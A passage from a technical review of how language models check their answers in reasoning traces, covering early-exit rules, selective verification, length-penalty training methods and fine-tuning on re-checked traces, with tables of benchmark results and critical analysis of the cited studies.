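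Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases in which earlier steps contained planted errors and the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct self-check in its trace. These checks all counted as decorative. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations of the ignored check. When they did this at the most effective layer, the model answered correctly in about 51% of the cases. In those cases, the check already contained what the model needed, and it had no effect only because the model didn't use it.

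## Which problems need checking after the answer?

An average loss combines problems where checking can't change the result with problems where it can. Suppose early exit cuts off all reasoning after the first answer on a benchmark of 1,000 problems.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First answers right | 784 | 100 | 884 |
| Rescues lost by exiting | 8 | 36 | 44 |
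| Spoilings avoided by exiting | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Loss in points | 0 | 15 | 3 |

Early exit lowers the score by three points on average, but the loss is 15 points on hard problems and zero on easy ones. With equal numbers of each, the same model and method would lose 7.5 points.

A "hard" problem here is one that the model often gets wrong at first but can still correct. If a problem is far beyond the model's ability, checking helps as little as it does on an easy one, because no check leads to the right answer. The difference between real benchmarks is smaller than in the example, but in the exit test by Kang and colleagues, the loss on AIME 2025 was still nearly twice the loss on MATH-500.

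### Checks by level of difficulty

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, counted the checks in reasoning traces for 1,000 MATH training problems. The traces apparently came from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers had a language model label each paragraph by type, such as restating the problem or verifying a result, and counted a paragraph as a check if it verified something or stated a final conclusion. They also made the reasoning model answer after every paragraph to find when it first gave the right answer. The table covers the problems that the reasoning model solved.

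| MATH level | Problems solved | Checks before the first right answer | Checks after it | Share of checks that came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 84 | 0.25 | 10.31 | 2% |
| 2 | 172 | 0.94 | 11.97 | 7% |
| 3 | 197 | 2.20 | 16.47 | 12% |
| 4 | 210 | 2.30 | 17.46 | 12% |
| 5 (hardest) | 232 | 4.38 | 19.62 | 18% |

The number of checks before the first right answer grows about seventeenfold from the easiest level to the hardest, while the number after it roughly doubles. Belkhiter and colleagues treat the later checks as wasted and the earlier ones as useful. Only the earlier checks could have helped the model reach the right answer, but many of them may have confirmed steps that were already correct. Calling the later checks wasted requires knowing that the answer was already right. The table also leaves out the 105 problems that the model got wrong, 62 of which were at level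 5.

Their exit rule, TRACES, uses the same labels. It stops a trace when checks start to outnumber paragraphs that restate the problem or recall a definition, and the model then has 100 tokens to answer. The table shows the results at a fairly cautious threshold of 0.4.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, early exit | Change (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
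| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 91.0% | 90.9% | −0.1 | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 92.3% | 89.2% | −3.1 | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2023 and 2024 | 48.3% | 41.7% | −6.7 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 88.2% | 89.4% | +1.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | IMO AnswerBench | 32.8% | 30.0% | −2.8 | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | BeyondAIME | 38.0% | 24.0% | −14.0 | 22% |

On BeyondAIME, a competition set harder than AIME, early exit lost more than a third of the right answers. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore limit their claim of comparable accuracy mainly to the standard benchmarks. The loss didn't always grow with difficulty. IMO AnswerBench had the lowest score with full traces but a much smaller loss than BeyondAIME, and Qwen3-8B gained five points on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME loss was only four problems out of 60, from a single run.

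As with other exit rules, some of the loss on hard problems probably comes from stopping the model before it finishes its solution. A model that checks its steps more often before it has an answer can trigger this rule too soon, and 100 tokens leave little room to finish. Simple length limits can also stop a model too soon. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on AIME, a limit of 12,000 words improved results, but limits of 5,000 and especially 2,000 words caused accuracy to collapse.

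### Accuracy along the trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at each tenth of their length and made the model choose an answer immediately. They tested three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models on GPQA-Diamond and on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro.

On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace, the part that exit methods are designed to cut as redundant. The gains depended on the content of the traces. Traces of the same length from other questions changed accuracy by −18.4 to +3.0 points across the two benchmarks, while the real traces raised it by 18.1 to 33.1 points.

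But cutting traces at fixed fractions can't separate checking an answer from reaching a first answer late. The end of a trace also tends to state the conclusion. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), in which other models read parts of a trace, has the same problem. On GPQA-Diamond, the final 1,000 tokens raised the readers' accuracy by 10.9 points over the question alone, but they could get much of that gain by copying the answer.

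Ballon and colleagues also compared each model's answer before any reasoning with its answer after the full trace. Some wrong answers became right, but right answers became wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. They suggest that long reasoning sometimes misleads models on harder questions.

Lucky first guesses could account for most of these losses. Suppose a model starts by guessing among the four options of each GPQA question and ends with 60% accuracy. By chance, it will have started with the right answer on a quarter of the 40% of questions it ends up getting wrong, so 10% of all questions count as lost although the model never knew the answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. With ten options and a final accuracy of 70%, the same calculation gives 3%, not far below the observed rate.

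Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially over the last tenth of the trace because of a formatting problem, not because late reasoning harmed its answers. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of its traces contained the formatting for a boxed answer, which made the model more likely to choose "A".

### Right answers that later reasoning changes

Late reasoning can also do harm. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each trace at its line breaks and made the model answer after every piece. They call it harmful overthinking when any of these forced answers is right but the final answer is wrong.

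Most of the tests used models that reason about images. The rate was 3.9% of problems for one model on a set of diagram questions and about 23% for another on visual mathematics. For two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1, it was 22.1% and 20.3% on GPQA, and 33.3% for both on AIME 2025.

These rates are much higher than the audit by Nguyen and colleagues would suggest. In that audit, for two of the three models, only about 1% of the answers that followed a right answer on AIME 2026 were wrong. One reason for the gap may be the number of attempts. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 pieces, so a model that switched among the four options had well over a hundred chances to name the right one. The AIME sample also seems to have been very small, since every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/36.

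Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet the harmful rate among solved problems was 24% on free-form questions and only 11% on multiple-choice ones. This is a good argument that blind guessing isn't the whole explanation. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the free-form questions may have been harder, and a forced answer can pick up an intermediate value that happens to be right.

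*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a more careful measurement, with 16 answers at each point. Across six models, an average of 64% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy. Even with 16 answers, the measurements are noisy. If the true chance of a right answer is 75%, the standard error at one point is about 11 percentage points, so the highest of many measurements will usually be too high.

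Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify the mistakes in 4,842 harmful traces. Most came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and calculation errors were never the most common kind. In one example, the model had correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly claimed that two were missing and answered five. Rereading an image may be a riskier check than repeating a sum, because the model can misread the image.

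They also stopped traces once the answer had stayed the same for several pieces. With a wait of five pieces, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. They conclude that early stopping doesn't protect right answers. But accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of problems with a right answer at some point in the trace, which is 82.7% for the stopped traces and 76.6% for the full ones. Stopping a trace early can't add right answers, so the two shares must come from different runs or different ways of counting.

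### Checking only some answers

If checks help on some problems and harm on others, a system could check only the answers that seem likely to benefit. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces such a system, SEVRA, built around Qwen3-4B. The model first attempts a problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A small classifier, the gate, then uses the problem, the attempt and signs such as whether the attempt reached the limit to predict whether a check would repair the answer. If the gate triggers checking, the same model carries out at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back or solving the problem another way. It is instructed to change the answer only if a check fails.

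Each problem then has one of four outcomes. Dip and colleagues report accuracy and the share of right answers that became wrong, and the other shares follow by arithmetic. These are the figures for MATH-500, as percentages of all problems:

| Outcome | Check every answer | Check when the gate approves (48.2% of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 2.2% | 1.0% |
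| Right both times | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Wrong both times | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Final accuracy | 75.5% | 76.3% |

The gate kept nearly all the repairs with half the checks and more than halved the broken answers. Accuracy rose by 17.3 points from 59.0% on the first attempts.

Most of this gain probably came from finishing work that the token limit had cut off. When Dip and colleagues raised the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens without adding a check, the model scored 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens in total than the selective system. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) offers related evidence that extra computation matters more than any particular moment in a trace. When total token budgets were matched, only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs had a point in the trace whose value fresh computation could not reproduce.

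The GSM8K results show the role of the token limit more directly. Of the 1,319 first attempts, 38 ran out of tokens. Checking raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6%, a gain of 14 answers, which accounts for the whole improvement from selective checking. On the 1,281 completed attempts, checking lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, a loss of about 14 answers, so checking everything brought no net gain. Given the reported number of correct answers that checking made wrong, it can have repaired only a handful of the roughly 55 completed attempts that were wrong to begin with.

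The checks lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 76.5% to 72.3%. They changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8% from wrong to right.

### Weak checks and useless checks

When a check repairs few errors, the check itself may be poor, and a better one could have corrected the answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when they check. They sorted 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces into 17 types. A language model did most of the sorting, and they compared its labels with those of human experts.

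When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, and in all five it changed only the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the two models' checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little, and the models rarely worked out why an attempt had failed.

Chen and colleagues give one exception. DeepSeek-R1 found that a triangle had an area of 81 according to the coordinates in the problem's drawing code, although the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure and started again without them. The check helped because it identified the cause of the contradiction, and therefore what to change.

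They then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong first answer. They cut each trace just after that answer and gave the model instructions and examples for a fuller reflection, including looking for the cause of an error and adjusting its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69.3%. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, and the original checks had failed because they were weak.

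The instructions' contribution is less certain. Chen and colleagues report no control in which the models continued from the same point without the instructions, and a fresh attempt might have corrected some of the answers anyway. They also gave the instructions only when the answer was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers a fuller reflection would make wrong. If 90% of first answers are right and reflection corrects 69.3% of the others, it raises accuracy only if it makes fewer than 7.7% of the right ones wrong, and the checks on CommonsenseQA made about 7.8% wrong.

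Shallow checking may also become less common as models improve. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model, and found that it monitored its own work more effectively.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can test more directly whether a check could have mattered by planting an error before it and counting how often the model catches the error. Zhao and colleagues planted errors in the numbers, but their test gave the model no chance to go back and find them.

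Other experiments insert text that isn't an ordinary error. The insertions in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) include empty confirmations such as "Yeah, that seems correct," which contain no faulty step for a check to find. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting hints that steered models away from something they normally included in over 99% of their replies. With the hints, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% of cases with extreme hints and 44% with plausible ones. Models tend to follow what is already in their trace, which should make their own mistakes harder to catch, but a calculation can't expose a hint as it might expose a mistake.

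In the closest test, Ballon and colleagues used natural errors. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model, which either answered at once or continued the reasoning first. The table shows how often the second model was right on GPQA-Diamond, with ranges across pairs of models.

| Part of the wrong trace given | Right when answering at once | Right after more reasoning |
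|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 20.8% to 34.1% | 42.9% to 68.1% |
| First 80% | 16.4% to 24.6% | 25.5% to 50.3% |

When a second model received 80% of a wrong trace and had to answer at once, it did no better than guessing among four options. When it could reason further, it recovered a quarter to a half of the answers, so later reasoning can overturn a wrong conclusion. It recovered fewer when it had received more of the wrong trace. A check after the first answer has the same difficulty, because a complete wrong solution is already in the text.

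These figures don't show how often the second model caught the error. It may have solved the question afresh without noticing any error, and the comparison doesn't include its accuracy without the wrong trace. The test also doesn't measure how often a model catches a mistake in its own finished answer, because the second model was different from the first.

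## What happens when models are trained to write shorter traces?

Length training, unlike early exit and reflection suppression, changes the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer gets the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 20,000.

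A length term in the reward gives it a reason to stop.

### A reward with a length term

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare the length of each right attempt with that of the other right attempts at the same problem:

> reward for a right answer = 1 − α × σ((length − m) / s)
>
> reward for a wrong answer = 0

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is below 1, sets how much length affects the reward. A correct answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

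Suppose the model makes three attempts. Two are right, with 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and one is wrong, with 1,000. Then m is 3,000 and s is 1,000. With α at 0.2, the rewards are:

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 2,000 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.946 | +0.519 |
| Right, long | 4,000 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.854 | +0.381 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −0.900 |

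The last column determines how training changes the probability of each attempt. It is positive for both correct attempts, so both become more likely, the shorter one by slightly more. The wrong attempt is the shortest but gets no reward for being short.

If the model makes only the two right attempts, their rewards stay the same, but each is now compared only with the other. The short one scores +0.092 and the long one −0.092, so training makes the long attempt less likely even though it is right. Without the length term, the two would have tied and the model would have learned nothing from them. On easy problems, where nearly every attempt is right, the length term teaches the model only to write less. Training also applies the same score to every token of an attempt, so it can't distinguish a superfluous check from a useful step.

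Arora and Zanette also analyse an idealised model that can learn its answers to each problem separately, and conclude that the reward can shorten traces without lowering accuracy. But a model that is always right has no use for checks, so this analysis leaves open what happens to a model that is sometimes wrong.

The length term for Kimi k1.5, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in early 2025, was less strict about wrong answers. According to *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), the longest attempt in a group scores 0 for length, the shortest scores 1, and the others fall in between. A wrong attempt can score at most 0.5 for length. With the usual reward for a right answer added, the three attempts in the example score 1.67, 1.00 and 0.50. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones, but of two wrong attempts the shorter one earns more, even if the problem needed more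 reasoning.

After Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for only 100 steps, its traces were 16% shorter on AIME 2024, with slightly higher accuracy, and 30% shorter on MATH, with a 1% loss of accuracy. On GSM8K they were about 50% shorter, with similar accuracy. Deng and colleagues later ran the published model on five mathematics sets and found that it used 29% fewer tokens and lost an average of 1.2 points of accuracy. It lost 4.7 points on one of the sets, which has questions from the 2023 Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam.

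### Target lengths

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) reward the model for answering correctly and for keeping to the length requested in the prompt, so the user can choose the length for each question. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, when both reasoned at the same length.

*L1* has two versions of the length reward. One rewards the model for hitting the target exactly, and the other lets it finish sooner. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver used both on its model. Naver trained it for about 300 steps with exact targets, to teach it to control its length, and then for about 100 steps with the targets as maximums, to encourage it to use fewer tokens where it could. The targets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

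When the prompt sets an exact token target, the amount of checking depends partly on that target. A model has to fill the remaining tokens to earn the full reward if it reaches its answer early, and has to skip checks if it reaches it late. The length of such a trace is therefore weak evidence of how much checking the problem needed.

### Rewarding earlier exits

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) uses early exit during training. The model writes one complete trace, and the software cuts it at eight random points. At each cut, the software inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering" and the end-of-thinking marker, and the model gives an answer. The first right answer along the trace earns a reward of 1, each later right answer earns half as much as the one before, and wrong answers earn nothing.

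Suppose there are only four cuts, and the answers at the cuts and at the end of the trace are, in order, wrong, right, right, wrong and right. The rewards are 0, 1, ½, 0 and ¼, which average 0.35. The complete trace ends with the right answer but scores below average, so training discourages it in favour of exiting at the second or third cut.

This reward penalizes only the text after the first right answer, so when a check rescues a wrong first answer, the first exit after the check still earns the full reward. As with any hindsight exit point, locating the first right answer requires knowing the true answer, but only during training. Afterwards the model stops on its own, without trial answers or a threshold.

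Dai and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. They also trained each model with a reward for right answers only, and with a length penalty like that of Arora and Zanette. The table gives average accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Right answers only | With length penalty | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0% (9,147) | 76.0% (9,248) | 74.5% (3,700) | 76.1% (3,556) |
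| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.4% (5,727) | 79.2% (6,809) | 77.2% (3,699) | 81.1% (3,253) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% (8,293) | 82.3% (8,150) | 82.6% (4,914) | 84.3% (4,922) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% (7,251) | 85.5% (7,521) | 84.5% (4,604) | 85.8% (4,322) |

The abstract reports token reductions of 35.4% to 61.1% and accuracy gains of 0.72 to 6.08 points. The smallest reduction seems to be an error, because the token counts give at least 40% for every model. The largest accuracy gain has little to do with shorter traces, since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 6.0 points from training on right answers alone, with traces as long as before.

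The choice of baseline matters even more for the length penalty. The penalty appears to raise the 7B model's accuracy by 4.5 points over the untrained model, but it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on right answers only. Comparing any length-trained model with its untrained starting point mixes the effect of more practice with the effect of writing less, so a gain from practice can hide a loss from missing checks. Some losses are large enough to see even against the untrained model. On AIME 2024, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 64.4% before training to 55.0% with the length penalty, while S-GRPO kept it at 64.4%.

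### What a length reward does to reflection

Deng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Kimi k1.5 length reward to see what shorter traces leave out. They counted how often the traces used "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", which usually signal reflection, and compared the result with that of their own method, REA-RL.

- A small model finds the first point in each attempt where the answer appears, and the software cuts the rest. The model being trained writes a final answer from what is left, and the shortened copy joins the training alongside the original. If the cut turned a right answer wrong, the researchers discard the copy, so training doesn't penalise a check that rescued the answer.
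- The reward for shortness goes only to right answers.
- Attempts with very few reflection words lose reward. The penalty starts below roughly one such word per 225 tokens, so an attempt with one per 450 tokens loses half a point, and an attempt with more than one per 225 tokens gains nothing extra.

The table compares the untrained model, the length reward alone and REA-RL. The counts of reflection words are estimates based on the average response length and the average distance between these words.

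| Benchmark, easiest first | Accuracy: untrained | Length reward | REA-RL | Reflection words per response: untrained | Length reward | REA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 13 | 0.5 | 5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 36 | 17 | 19 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 81.8% | 72.2% | 82.1% | 42 | 18 | 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 57 | 32 | 37 |
| AIME 2024 | 48.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 123 | 81 | 94 |

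After training with the length reward, the model used about one reflection word in every two responses on GSM8K. In the example Deng and colleagues print, the trained model writes a 103-token trace, makes an error while planning the solution and never returns to it.

The length reward lowered accuracy on the easier sets but barely changed it on AMC and AIME, whereas early exit tends to lose the most accuracy on hard problems. The way the reward is calculated may explain the difference. Before training, the model got all four attempts right on 46.5% of the training questions and at least one right on 74.0%. Training used only questions with at least one right attempt, so in roughly 63% of the groups at the start of training, the attempts' rewards differed only because of length. The procedure also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so even a small difference in length counts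 heavily. On hard problems, most groups contain wrong attempts, so the model has to keep whatever helps it get the answer right.

Deng and colleagues report that REA-RL reduced the number of reflection words per token by 22% on the three easier sets and by only 4% on the two harder ones. The number per response fell more, by about a third on AMC and a quarter on AIME, mostly because the traces became shorter.

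Word counts alone don't explain the accuracy figures. On the Gaokao questions, the two trained models wrote responses of the same average length with almost the same number of reflection words, but their accuracy differed by ten points. The averages don't show how reflections were spread across questions, and the model with the length reward may have written none on most questions and many on a few.

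The training runs with parts of the method removed are better evidence. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 77.4%. Adding the penalty for too little reflection raised it to 82.1%, above the untrained model's 80.4%. But the penalty also lengthened the traces, from 51% of the untrained model's tokens with the length reward alone to 72%, so some of the gain may come from the extra working rather than from reflection itself.

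A tight token limit also hides the accuracy loss from the length reward. With 16,000 tokens allowed per question, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 76.9% after training. With 8,000 allowed, it was 75.1% both before and after, because the untrained model ran out of tokens more often. A test at the lower limit alone would have shown large token savings with no loss of accuracy.

REA-RL is one of several attempts to shorten traces without removing reflection. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), for example, coordinates a penalty on reflection with a penalty on length.

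### Text after the first right answer

Deng and colleagues also measured how much of each trace came after the first right answer, using a 32-billion-parameter model that was given the true answer. Before REA-RL training, traces averaged about 3,800 tokens up to that point and about 1,300 after it, over the five sets. After training, the averages were about 3,200 and 360.

The text after the first right answer therefore shrank by almost three quarters, but about two fifths of all the saved tokens came from before that answer, even though the method was designed to penalise only what follows it. With a plain length reward, which doesn't target the text after the answer, Deng and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall after about 1,000 training steps, once traces had shrunk below 70% of their original length. They think the model began to drop steps it needed at that point.

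### Training on pruned traces

Another approach trains the model to imitate shorter examples instead of using a length reward. Zhao and colleagues took 300 of Nemotron3-Nano-30B's own traces on MATH problems and deleted the half of the steps that had the least effect on the answer when altered. They then trained the model on the shortened traces.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
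|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| On traces with the least important words removed | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| On short traces that the model wrote after seeing concise examples | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| On traces with the lowest-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper's method cut traces from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of 33%. The paper reports them as 66% shorter, but they are about 66% as long as the old ones. On GSM8K the cut is 20%.

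The comparison with the other two methods suggests that what gets deleted matters. The model trained on its own concise answers scored nine points lower on MATH with traces of about the same length. The 11-point gain on GSM8K is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 76%, well below the 92% that the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored in tests by Deng and colleagues, so something in the set-up probably held it back. The whole-number scores also suggest a small test sample.

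This model has 30 billion parameters, while the models that Arora and Zanette, Dai and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues trained had at most 14 billion. But its traces were short from the start. A model that writes 732 tokens on a MATH problem has far less repeated checking to cut than one that writes 4,000.

### Why unchanged accuracy means less after training

If a model is trained to write shorter traces and its accuracy doesn't change, the checks it stopped writing may still have mattered, because the model can learn to replace them. With an early exit, unchanged accuracy does show that the missing text made no difference on average, unless the model resumed its reasoning in the reply.

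A model trained to write shorter traces can check its work earlier and catch more of its mistakes before it has an answer. It can also check in fewer words, for example by substituting its answer into the problem once where it used to work the problem through three times. It may also check without writing anything. Using probes, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can signal whether its answer is right, and training could teach the model to continue only when that signal is weak.

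Such a change can make useful checks look as if they added nothing. Suppose that 78% of a model's first answers are right, and that later checks rescue 4% of all problems and spoil 1%, so its final accuracy is 78 + 4 − 1 = 81%. After training, the model checks its steps as it goes, gets 81% of its first answers right and stops there. Final accuracy is unchanged and the trace is much shorter, but the later checks had added three points before training. Cutting the original model's traces at the first answer would have shown this, because accuracy would have fallen to 78%.

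### When the reward depends on cutting the trace

Some researchers try to train models directly to make the trace matter to the answer. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards for this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, each added to the usual reward for a right answer. Two of them involve cutting part of the trace, and neither includes a term for its length. Early Answering rewards the model if the cut changes its answer, and Causal Importance of Reasoning rewards it if the cut lowers the probability of its answer.

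The researchers trained the model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on new puzzles of those kinds and on five other kinds.

| Reward added | Average tokens in trace | Steps that inform the answer | Accuracy, trained kinds | Accuracy, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Early Answering | 350 | 41% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| Causal Importance of Reasoning | 316 | 31% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
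| CRoS | 1,762 | 54% | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The two cutting rewards shortened the traces by more than 80%. Another language model judged that 27% and 30% of these traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under CRoS, the paper's own reward. CRoS shuffles the steps of a trace and gives a higher reward when shuffling makes the answer less likely, so the model can't increase its reward by leaving information out.

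Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a cut also removes information. If a trace contains little that helps, the final answer is partly a guess and is likely to change wherever the trace is cut. The model can therefore earn the reward by reasoning less. This lowered its score by at most two points on the kinds of puzzles it trained on, but by 7.6 points on other kinds, leaving it below the 37.0% it had scored before any training. Testing only on familiar kinds of puzzles would have made most of the trace seem unnecessary.

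A related reward, Adding Mistakes, acts directly on checking. It inserts an error into the trace and rewards the model if its answer changes, so a model that notices and corrects the error loses the reward. After this training, 12% of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", which the researchers used as a sign of self-correction, compared with 18% for the model trained on right answers alone. On a number puzzle, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80%. Accuracy was the same on the kinds of puzzle used in training and 1.2 points higher on the others, so accuracy alone did not show that the model had become less likely to correct itself.

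## Does reflection help a model learn even if it rarely changes an answer?

A verification passage can correct the answer to the problem at hand, and it can also improve a model that later trains on the text. A solution that ends with a second method may teach a student model something even when the first method had already given the right answer. Kang and colleagues found that the text after the first answer added only a few points at inference, and they also tested how useful that text is as training material.

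### Training on traces with more re-checks

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example traces token by token. Kang and colleagues took a published collection of mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had Qwen3-8B write a second set of traces for the same problems. They kept the traces that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. They then cut each trace at its first candidate answer, at its second, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, the model that had written the trace added a final reply, so every example read as a finished solution.

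This gave six datasets with different amounts of re-checking. Because longer examples use more tokens, the researchers dropped problems until each dataset held 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first answer had 6,754 problems at about 4,100 tokens each, and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405 problems at about 8,200 tokens each.

The students were two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 35.3% and 7.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks before training. The table shows how many points the sixth-answer set gained over the first-answer set, averaged over the two students.

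| Model that wrote the training traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From text after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Students trained on more re-checks also wrote more of them. With the Qwen3-8B traces, they wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after the first answer, for a gain of 0.3 points. Their first answers were right more often, although they wrote about the same number of tokens before giving them.

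Kang and colleagues conclude that reflections in training data help a model get the answer right the first time but do little to help it fix mistakes. The first claim is well supported, because the gain appeared with both sources of traces and the better dataset had only half as many problems.

The second half follows largely from the design. According to the paper, every cut trace solves its problem, so the answers at all six cuts must have been right. The students therefore saw many confirmations and hardly any corrections, so they couldn't have learned much about correcting mistakes from these traces. The 0.3-point difference is also too small to measure on these benchmarks, which have 1,318 problems in total. If detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,170 questions, as in the earlier example, detecting a 0.3-point difference takes about 52,000.

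It is less clear why the extra text improved the first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that re-checks expose the student to several ways of solving a problem, but they have not tested this. Chen and colleagues found that most of DeepSeek-R1's checks repeat its earlier reasoning, which fits poorly with that explanation. The repetition itself could help, since a student that reads the key steps of a solution six times gets more practice on them. Students trained on short traces probably did not do worse because they learned to rush, since they didn't reach their first answers any sooner.

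The choice of traces also limits the result. Models state more answers on easy problems than on hard ones (Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025), so requiring a trace to state the right answer more than six times favours problems that the teacher found easy. Students might learn more from re-checks of harder problems, because these contain more real corrections, or less, because more of them go wrong. Both students were small and started from low scores, and a stronger model may already know what they learned from the extra text.

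### Training on corrected mistakes

For a second experiment, Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with at least one change from a wrong answer to a right one and a trace in which every stated answer was right. They built five training datasets from these problems, varying the share of problems that came with the corrective trace. The last columns give the chance that a student's next stated answer was right when its current one was wrong.

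| Share of corrective traces | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Chance of correcting, Llama | Chance of correcting, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 44.1% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 44.8% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 43.1% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 44.4% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Neither accuracy nor the chance of correcting an error rises with the share of corrective traces. For each student, the accuracies follow no particular order and span 1.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The four-point gain in the first experiment is much larger than that, but the part credited to later text is not.

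Fine-tuning of this kind may be a poor way to teach correction. The student learns to reproduce the whole trace, so a corrective example teaches it to write the wrong answer as well as the correction. The measure may also hide some progress, because Llama was wrong on almost three quarters of the problems and many of those were probably too hard for it. Repeating wrong answers to those problems lowers its measured chance of correcting, even if it gets better at correcting the ones it can solve. The experiment is good evidence that seeing more corrections doesn't make a small model better at them, but other kinds of training might.

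### Before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues also compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model and by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy gain from the text after the first answer grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points, respectively.

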